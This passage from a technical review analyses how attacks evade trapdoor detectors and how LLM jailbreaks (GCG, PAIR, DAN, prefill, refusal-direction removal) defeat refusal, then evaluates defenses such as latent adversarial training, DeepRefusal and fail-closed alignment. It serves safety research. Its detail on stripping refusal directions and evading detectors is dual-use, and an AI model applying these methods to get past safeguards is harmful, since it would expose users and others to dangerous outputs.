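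The defender cannot easily fix this. Making the trapdoor attract attacks less reliably would make the estimate less accurate, but the trapdoor would then catch fewer attacks.

Carlini also gave an argument that requires no estimate. Suppose an attacker can make two adversarial versions of each image, $x'$ and $x''$, whose activations are perpendicular ($g(x')\cdot g(x'') = 0$), and picks one at random. According to Carlini, the detector can then catch at most half of the attacks, because a signature that closely matches one version cannot closely match the other.

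This needs two conditions that Carlini did not spell out. For perpendicular activations, the similarities to any one signature satisfy

$$\cos^2(g(x'), S_\Delta) + \cos^2(g(x''), S_\Delta) \le 1$$

so they cannot both exceed $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. With a lower threshold, a signature halfway between the two activations would catch both. The argument also assumes a single signature, whereas a defender with several trapdoors for the same class might have one that matches each version. It is a thought experiment too, since Carlini did not report making such pairs. Still, it identifies a limit on this kind of detector that has nothing to do with secrecy: if attacks can produce sufficiently varied activations, no single signature will match most of them.

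### The amended defense

Carlini had offered to test the defense before its final publication, so the published paper describes the attacks and includes a reply. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic version and proposed two changes. The first is to compare only a random subset of neurons, drawn from several layers instead of one, and to keep changing the subset. They had found that about 900 neurons, sampled from anywhere after the first two layers of the traffic sign network, were enough to catch more than 96% of standard attacks. The second is to plant several trapdoors for each class, so that an attacker has more of them to avoid.

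They tested both changes on handwritten digits. An attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version, but only about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attacker. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signatures, the two changes together reduced the success rate to below 40%.

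A defense that fails four times in ten is still weak, and several earlier detectors had worked better on digits than on color photographs. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary. Carlini did not test the amended version and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested a version with random neurons the following year, using CIFAR-10 classifiers that the defense's designers had trained. The trapdoor defense was another of the four detectors they attacked. At a 5% false positive rate, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with pixel changes limited to about a third of the usual amount. The designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Even at a 50% false positive rate, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time. The designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector. It is less clear how well several trapdoors per class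 would have resisted the attack, because the description of the test could mean either several trapdoors or one trapdoor made of several squares.

A second test aimed to produce activations that the detector has to accept. In *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2021) altered images so that their activations moved towards the average for real images of the protected class and away from those of trial images that the detector had flagged. They also required the activations of each altered image to fall within the range that real images of the class produce. This black-box attack evaded several configurations and variants of the defense. Because the altered images produce activations similar to those of real images of the class, flagging unusually low similarity to the trapdoor would not detect them either.

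### Trapdoors in text classifiers

The same sequence occurred with text classifiers. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) adapted trapdoors to detect universal triggers, which are short strings of words that push a classifier towards a chosen answer when added to any text. Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 in most cases.

In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) searched for triggers that fooled the classifier but made the detector respond much as it does to ordinary text. On movie reviews, the detector caught 99.5% of standard triggers in a convolutional network, but only 1.7% of the new ones. In a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, it caught 100% of standard triggers and 36.1% of the new ones.

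Evading the detector sometimes weakened the attack. Standard triggers reduced the recurrent network's accuracy on movie reviews from 77.7% to zero, while evasive triggers reduced it to 24.5%. In the convolutional network, evasive triggers reduced accuracy to 0.7%, so avoiding the trapdoors barely weakened the attack.

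## Do all jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction?

Researchers have to discover the mechanism behind a chatbot's refusals, unlike the trapdoors that Shan and colleagues planted. The best-known proposal is that refusal depends on the refusal direction. If every jailbreak lowered activations along that direction, a defender would only need to protect that direction, but this may not stop jailbreaks if some work without lowering those activations.

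### How researchers found the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model they studied on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat software wraps a user's message in a fixed template, so the same few tokens follow every instruction. At each of those tokens and each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for the harmful instructions and subtracted the average for the harmless ones:

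$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token. The researchers tried each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing, adding it had to cause refusals, and neither change was supposed to affect other behavior much.

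Adding and removing are simple operations on an activation $x$:

$$x_{\text{added}} = x + r \qquad\qquad x_{\text{removed}} = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Removal sets the activation's component along the direction, $\hat{r}^\top x$, to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

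Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but some of their own results suggest that it is not always necessary. They edited models' weights so that the models could never produce the direction, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it from every activation. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9%. That fell to 4.4% when the researchers included the model's default system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. With that prompt, Llama 2 could apparently still withhold harmful answers without the direction. The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models.

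Even if refusal always required the refusal direction, a jailbreak might leave activation along that direction high but stop it from affecting the answer.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffixes, but its activation fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

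They then examined the eight attention heads (components that bring in information from other tokens) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix in the prompt, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This is a plausible account of how the suffix works, but it covers only one suffix on one small model.

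In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared six prompt attacks, including optimized suffixes, human-written jailbreaks, and persuasive rewrites. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, averaged across layers. All six attacks lowered this similarity, by up to 83% compared with the same requests without an attack. Removing the direction also sharply raised the attack success rate in all four models they tested. They conclude that the attacks share the mechanism of suppressing this direction.

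This is the broadest evidence for a shared mechanism, but most of it is correlational. Coalson and Hong did not restore the direction during the attacks to see whether refusal returned. They also found that attacks can affect refusal in different ways in a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained to refuse along several directions. The suffix attack GCG lowered the first five of these by 10–15% each. PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until it works, lowered the first two by more than half and the next three by less. PAIR nevertheless succeeded only 1.5% of the time, so even a large drop along some refusal directions does not guarantee a jailbreak.

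### Harmfulness apart from refusal

The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method cannot easily distinguish these concepts, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues identified a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. They found that adding the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing whether it interprets the instruction as harmful. They also found that a model may represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

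The two directions come from different tokens. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from the template tokens that follow it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both in Llama 3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks of three types, and found a different pattern for each:

| Attack | What it does to the request | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
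|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to adopt a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

These readings come from layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Around layer 12 the directions are closely aligned, so an attack can hardly lower the reading along one without also lowering the reading along the other.

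The result for PAIR is the most direct challenge to the idea of a shared mechanism, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. In their list of contributions, however, Chua and colleagues state that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which contradicts their own measurements for PAIR. The harmfulness reading for PAIR may have been low because PAIR rewords the request, and the new wording really did look less harmful to the model.

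They then measured activations during the answer, using a second pair of directions computed from the first 32 tokens of the answer. Harmfulness and refusal both became strongly active with DAN and PAIR, much as they did when the model answered openly harmful requests, but only moderately active with CodeAttack. A model can therefore represent its answer as harmful and produce activations associated with refusing while it continues to comply. Chua and colleagues suggest that these signals come too late to change the answer.

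Their comparison leaves out suffix attacks, the type with the clearest evidence of suppressing the refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them.

### Comparisons across more attacks

He and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods, including a suffix attack. In each model they identified the attention head that pushes the output most strongly towards refusal words, then measured how active it was during each attack. They scaled the readings so that plain harmful requests score 1. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B and for Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on Llama. The strongest refusal head is in the same position in both models.

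| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.76 |

These figures don't support He and colleagues' conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal signals. GCG and PAIR left the head fully active in Llama 2. In Vicuna, PAIR lowered the head's activity, while three attacks that had lowered it by more than half in Llama 2 left it unchanged. An attack's effect on this head seems to depend heavily on the model, even when the models are closely related.

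However, this head is only one contributor to refusal, so GCG could leave it unchanged and still suppress the refusal direction by weakening other heads. GCG also raised the activity of an agreement-promoting head in Llama 2 from about zero to 0.98, on a scale where harmless requests score 1. An attack might therefore succeed by strengthening the signals that favor answering, without weakening those that favor refusal.

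In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. If successful jailbreaks shared an internal signature, a probe trained on some methods should also predict success on others.

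The probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models, and over 80% accurate in three, on the jailbreak methods they were trained on. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method averaged under 70% in most cases and was often worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, where the probes transferred better. The researchers infer that different attacks rely on different internal features.

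Another possible explanation is that some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well by identifying which method produced a prompt and predicting that method's usual result. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all successful attacks suppressed the same refusal direction. Kirch and colleagues changed how often models complied by using their probes to alter activations, so the probes had captured something that influences behavior. But this does not show that each attack uses a different mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes could not detect.

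### More than one direction can control refusal

Arditi and colleagues chose the best direction from a list of averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched activation space for any direction that controls refusal when someone adds or removes it. In every model they tested, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

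$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one from the activations, another often became weaker in later layers. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction must not change how closely the model's activations align with the other at any layer, and found several directions that pass. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard refusal direction.

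They also tested whether an attacker could suppress one of these independent directions through the prompt, by optimizing suffixes both to suppress it and to make the model comply. The suffixes suppressed it substantially and succeeded 36% of the time. However, the effect on the standard refusal direction was not reported, so the suffixes may have suppressed that one too.

Several jailbreak mechanisms could look like a single one. Suppose a model refuses when two signals satisfy $a + b \ge 1.5$, with $a = b = 1$ for plainly harmful requests and $a = b = 0$ for harmless ones. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests is $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found. But an attack can also succeed by removing only $a$ or only $b$. Both attacks halve the activation along $(1, 1)$, so a researcher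 who measured only that direction would conclude that they work in the same way.

Steering experiments can also hide such differences. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other noncompliance, such as declining dangerous requests or asking for missing information. The directions were quite different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. So a direction that causes refusal when researchers add it may not be the one the model normally uses.

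When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded its abilities, or treated it as human. These refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. Jailbreaks mostly don't target them, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

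### Attacks that start the model's answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer in an agreeable tone and lets the model continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that prefilling reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 15% in a model with 14 billion parameters.

The prefill attack adds words to the answer, which cannot change the activations for the request because a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction, are therefore identical with and without the attack. A probe trained to detect harmfulness at that position gave successful attacks on Qwen an average score of 0.975 out of 1, about the same as requests the model refused without a prefill.

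Refusal must therefore fail during the answer. To find out where, Kwon added a harmfulness direction to the activations at different points across the attacker's words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half of this span brought refusals back to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout, while the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The effect was not entirely specific to harmfulness, since random directions restored 14% on average in a closely related test.

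Kwon then blocked the model's attention to the attacker's words while the model generated its first few tokens. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was about 1%.

The same intervention also reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, an earlier version with no safety training and so no trained refusal for the attacker's words to suppress. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Safety training added a smaller effect, making the chat model more likely than the base model to switch to words of refusal once the attacker's words lost their influence.

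The study also shows that researchers could easily mistake a low reading for suppression. At the start of the answer, activation along the harmfulness direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. When Kwon replaced the attacker's words with an unrelated, harmless opening, the activation fell further, to −0.82. The reading had changed largely because the words at that position were different. Measurements at the template tokens after a request are less vulnerable to this problem because those tokens are always the same.

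### Whether the findings conflict

The PAIR jailbreak is the best test because three of the studies measured it and seem to disagree. Coalson and Hong found that it reduced activation along the refusal direction, while Chua and colleagues found the direction active. He and colleagues found that the main refusal head was unaffected in Llama 2 7B but less active in Vicuna 7B.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layers. Suppose that at some layer, the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ and the harmfulness direction $\hat{h}$ have cosine similarity $c$. Then the refusal reading is

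$$\hat{r}^\top x = c\,(\hat{h}^\top x) + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,(\hat{u}^\top x)$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to harmfulness, scaled to length 1. If $c$ is 0.8, an attack that lowers only the harmfulness reading by 1 also lowers the refusal reading by 0.8. If $c$ is close to 0, the refusal reading barely changes. Chua and colleagues found that $c$ is high in the middle layers and low in the late ones. PAIR could therefore lower refusal readings in the middle layers by making the request look less harmful, and leave them high at layer 27. An average across all layers would then fall, as Coalson and Hong found.

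The choice of layer also affects how much we can conclude from the PAIR result. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction with the strongest effect on refusal, but Chua and colleagues chose layer 27, where harmfulness and refusal were easy to tell apart. The refusal direction at that layer may have less influence on the answer. If so, PAIR could leave it active and still suppress whatever drives refusal earlier in the network.

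Token position may explain another apparent conflict. He et al. trained probes to distinguish harmful from safe prompts at the last token, and in the final layers of Llama 2 7B these probes still classified PAIR prompts as harmful. Chua et al. found that PAIR suppressed the harmfulness reading, but they took that reading at the end of the user's instruction. If the last token in He et al. belongs to the template, it is where Chua et al. measured refusal. The probes may then have detected the model's tendency to refuse, which would make the two results consistent.

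Papers define the refusal direction differently. Arditi and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The 2026 paper also measures activations at the last token of the prompt in one model and four tokens earlier in another. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Arditi and colleagues.

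These differences explain some of the disagreement, but the evidence still doesn't support the claim that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction. Prefill attacks leave it unchanged in the prompt, and the base-model result suggests that they work mostly without suppressing any safety mechanism. Suppression seems common among attacks that change the prompt, but its amount and location depend on the attack and the model. A defense that only strengthens the refusal signal at the end of the prompt would probably work better against DAN than against PAIR, because DAN lowers that signal and PAIR appears to leave it active.

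Studies comparing prompt attacks have mostly measured the refusal direction without intervening on it during the attacks. Restoring the direction during successful PAIR attacks, at the layer where it most affects refusal, would help show whether those attacks bypass it. Researchers would also need a control, because adding enough of the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, such as ones about yoga.

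## Training refusal to survive the loss of one direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, studied successful attacks of four types, including GCG and PAIR, on three models. They reset each prompt's activation along the refusal direction to the average for harmful requests without an attack, and all four types largely stopped working.

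The attacks had probably lowered the activation, since resetting it would have changed little if they had left it at its usual level. The test doesn't show why it was low. If PAIR's rewording makes a request look harmless to the model, the activation will also be low, and raising it will still cause a refusal.

Yu and colleagues concluded that a model should learn to refuse even without this direction. Their method and its successors adapt an older method, latent adversarial training.

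### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and rewards it for behaving well anyway. Searching for a new jailbreak prompt at every step is slow, so latent adversarial training alters the model's activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version that alternates between two steps. The first searches for the small change $\delta$ to a harmful request's activations that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

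$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ turns the request $x$ into activations, $g_\theta$ turns activations into an answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when that answer is likely. The second step keeps $\delta^*$ in place and adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal likely instead. The researchers altered activations in four layers at once, and only at the request's tokens.

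They combined this with refusal training and a similar method that alters the model's input vectors. On Llama 3 8B, attack success rates fell from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefill attacks, from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, and from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR. With refusal training alone, the rates were 13.5%, 3.9% and 14.3%. The retrained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The automated tests used only existing attack methods, and the researchers also found working jailbreaks by hand.

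### Whether it spreads refusal or concentrates it

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that this training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They had expected its random-looking disturbances to spread refusal over many. They compared the original chat model with one trained on altered input vectors and one trained with an earlier, untargeted form of latent adversarial training. For each model, they took the differences in activation between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then measured how much of the variation lay along the few directions that explained the most.

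| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Altered input vectors | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

The top two directions explained about 75% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% before. Most of the increase was in the second direction, so refusal became more two-dimensional. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction, but the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. It is clearer that training on altered input vectors did better than either.

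Coalson and Hong later recomputed and removed the refusal directions in models trained with the targeted version. Llama 3 8B then gave harmful answers 51.5% of the time and Gemma 2 2B 56.5%, but the rate was only 7% for Llama 2 7B and 0% for Gemma 2 9B. Without the training, all four gave harmful answers at least 60% of the time. Latent adversarial training therefore doesn't reliably spread refusal beyond one direction, and its effect depends heavily on the model and probably on the version used.

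Refusal may concentrate in the first place because training examples of refusal tend to start the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives how the first word of a refusal affects training. At the last layer, the gradient for one example is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the vector the model uses to score the first word of the refusal, $W$ contains these vectors for all words, and $p_i$ holds the model's current probabilities. Training moves activations against this gradient, towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes in the same direction, unless the second term happens to offset it.

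Labunets tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words for the refusals. More varied openings spread the refusal activations over more directions, and removing a single direction then reduced refusals less. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which an attacker with the weights could try.

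### Removing the direction at random

Latent adversarial training must search for a harmful disturbance to the model's activations at every step. Yu and colleagues argued that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst disturbance the search could find, so a defender can skip the search. Their method, ReFAT, recomputes the direction during training, removes it from the model's activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

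Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed this into DeepRefusal. They compute the refusal direction $\hat r$ once, before training, and then remove it at random places:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h_t^{(l)})$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches that equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $Q_l$ selects layers, and $M_{l,t}$ selects tokens within those layers. At the chosen $p = 0.5$, removing the direction affects about a quarter of the activations at any time. The affected locations are unpredictable, and training rewards the model for refusing regardless of where the signal is missing.

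DeepRefusal also trains the model to recover from a bad start. Some training examples contain the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. Xie and colleagues tested both parts on Llama 3 8B, and the attack success rates show that they do different jobs:

| Training | Direction removed | CodeAttack | Prefill | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 24% |
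| Recovery from bad starts only | 77.7% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 50% |
| Random removal only | 0.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 50% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

Random removal taught the model to refuse without the original direction but did almost nothing against prefill attacks. This fits Kwon's finding that these attacks work mainly through the model's tendency to continue a text the way it began.

Neither part alone helped against GCG, but together they nearly stopped it. GCG suffixes are optimized to make the model start its response by agreeing. A model that can refuse only at the start would then continue to comply, and a model that can recover only by using the refusal direction might fail because the suffix suppresses that direction. A model with both abilities could recover without the direction. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not record activations during the attacks.

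Results varied across the four models that Xie and colleagues tested. After training, no attack succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against Gemma 7B. But CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral 7B, compared with 86.5% before. Removing the refusal direction from the retrained Llama 2 7B produced harmful answers to 36.9% of requests.

The probability $p$ also had a large effect. In separate runs on Llama 3, removing the refusal direction still worked at least 73% of the time after training with $p$ at 0.3 or lower, but only 3.3% of the time with $p$ at 0.5. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 20% after training without removal to 28.5% with $p$ at 0.5 and 49.5% with $p$ at 1. Coalson and Hong found a larger effect on 50 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. After DeepRefusal training, the share answered fell from 98% to 70% for Llama 3 8B and from 98%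 to 34% for Gemma 2 2B.

They also attacked each retrained model by finding and removing the direction that now had the strongest effect on refusal. After this attack, Llama 3 8B trained with DeepRefusal gave harmful answers to 37.5% of requests. So training against the loss of one direction had partly moved refusal to another direction that an attacker could also find. This attack requires the model's weights, and a prompt with the same effect might be much harder to construct.

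### Building several refusal directions

Fail-closed alignment, the method that Coalson and Hong propose, tries to prevent this by repeating the process. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial breakdown leaves it locked. Each round has three steps:

1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful training example.
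3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while penalizing any change in its output on harmless requests.

After $k$ rounds, the removal is

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The model can't go back to an earlier direction, so it has to learn another way to refuse. The researchers ran ten rounds on five models and tested each with six prompt attacks:

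| Model | Average attack success before | After | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The main exception was FlipAttack, which disguises a request by changing its word order and still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. An attacker who can retry also succeeds more often than the average success rates indicate. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, attacks succeeded on 14% of requests to the retrained Llama 2 and 12% of requests to the retrained Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82% before retraining.

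Coalson and Hong tested whether the retrained Llama 3 had several refusal mechanisms. When they added any one of three directions while the model processed harmless requests, it answered fewer than 10% of them, so each direction could cause refusal by itself. Removing all ten directions raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten produced harmful answers 97% of the time.

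The 1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because training had rewarded refusal under much the same conditions. Removing one newly optimized direction was a more effective attack than removing all ten old ones, and led the model to give harmful answers to 17% of requests. That is still less than half the rate for DeepRefusal on the same model. Five of the ten old directions showed almost no activity on harmful requests, so the model's usual refusals seem to depend on the other five and on mechanisms nobody has identified.

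It is also unclear how much of the protection against prompts comes from redundancy. Across the same models and attacks, the average attack success rate was 2.1% for latent adversarial training and 1.6% for fail-closed alignment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet Llama 3 with latent adversarial training gave harmful answers about half the time once researchers removed its refusal direction. A model can therefore depend heavily on one direction and still resist prompt attacks, perhaps because the prompts don't suppress that direction enough. Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, answering 88.5% of them compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

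The best evidence for redundancy comes from changing only which directions are removed during training. On Gemma 2 2B, removing all earlier directions cut the attack success rate to about a fifth of what it was when only the latest one was removed.

The attacks in this evaluation were only partly adaptive. The researchers reran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN against every retrained model, so the searches could exploit any remaining weaknesses, and GCG could follow gradients through the new mechanisms. But all three methods search for prompts that produce a harmful answer, without specifically optimizing to suppress several refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues had already optimized suffixes to suppress one chosen direction, and an attacker could try the same with the new directions.

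On average, the attacks only partly lowered the five active directions, and Coalson and Hong take this as evidence that some direction always stays active enough to cause refusal. But nearly all of these attacks failed, so the averages are weak evidence of what happened inside the model in the few that succeeded.

### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) starts from the finding of Chua and colleagues that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the model's harmfulness signal active. If the two signals always rose together, the model would refuse whenever it recognized harm. For a harmful training request, the method adds the loss

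$$L = \max(0,\, m - \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}})) + \max(0,\, m - \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}}))$$

where $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the end of the user's request, $h_{\text{post}}$ is the activation at the template tokens after it, and $v_{\text{harm}}$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the harmfulness and refusal directions. Each term is zero once its cosine reaches $m$, which the researchers set to 0.5. Harmless requests have the opposite loss, which penalizes any positive cosine. Two similar losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch cases where the model recognizes harm only once it is writing. Training also rewards the text of refusals and penalizes changes to harmless answers.

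The loss raises each of the two signals separately on the same requests. Despite the method's name, it contains no term that links them, so any link has to emerge from training. The two directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers.

Chua and colleagues rescale a judge's average rating of the answers to a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, which is not the share of attacks that succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.06 for PAIR and from 0.66 to 0.01 for persuasive rewrites, but only from 0.35 to 0.29 for CodeAttack. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5 7B, where PAIR's score fell from 0.75 to 0.14 and CodeAttack's from 0.42 to 0.34.

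Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell too, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. This advantage disappeared in larger models. In Qwen2.5 72B, refusals of a second set of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Much of the improvement came from parts of the training other than the new losses. Training without those losses lowered the average score for three attacks on Llama from 0.49 to 0.23, and adding them lowered it to 0.12. The losses account for about 30% of the total reduction on Llama and about half on Qwen.

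HARC changed activations as intended for two of the three attacks that the researchers measured. In the retrained Llama, PAIR and DAN prompts activated both directions instead of one, much like openly harmful requests. CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones, where they had been before retraining, so HARC left this route open but did not push attackers onto it.

Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say gets almost no gradient from activations that are perpendicular to both directions. But the gradient of $\cos(h, v)$ with respect to $h$ has length

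$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which is largest when $h$ and $v$ are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data included none of the CodeAttack prompts, so the loss never applied to them. If so, training on disguised requests might help, and the researchers themselves suggest including such attacks when computing the directions.

HARC had the easiest test of any of these defenses. Chua and colleagues tested it on prompts from collections released with the attacks, and they state that they did not evaluate adaptive attacks designed around HARC's target. They also found that someone with the model's weights could undo the defense by training on about 160 harmful examples.

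### When nothing triggers refusal

An attacker must disable every redundant refusal mechanism, but how much harder this is depends on whether the mechanisms share a point of failure. Suppose a model refuses if any of three mechanisms is active, and an attack disables each one 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attack disables all three only 0.1% of the time. If all three mechanisms depend on the model internally classifying the request as harmful, an attack that prevents this classification 10% of the time also disables all three 10% of the time.

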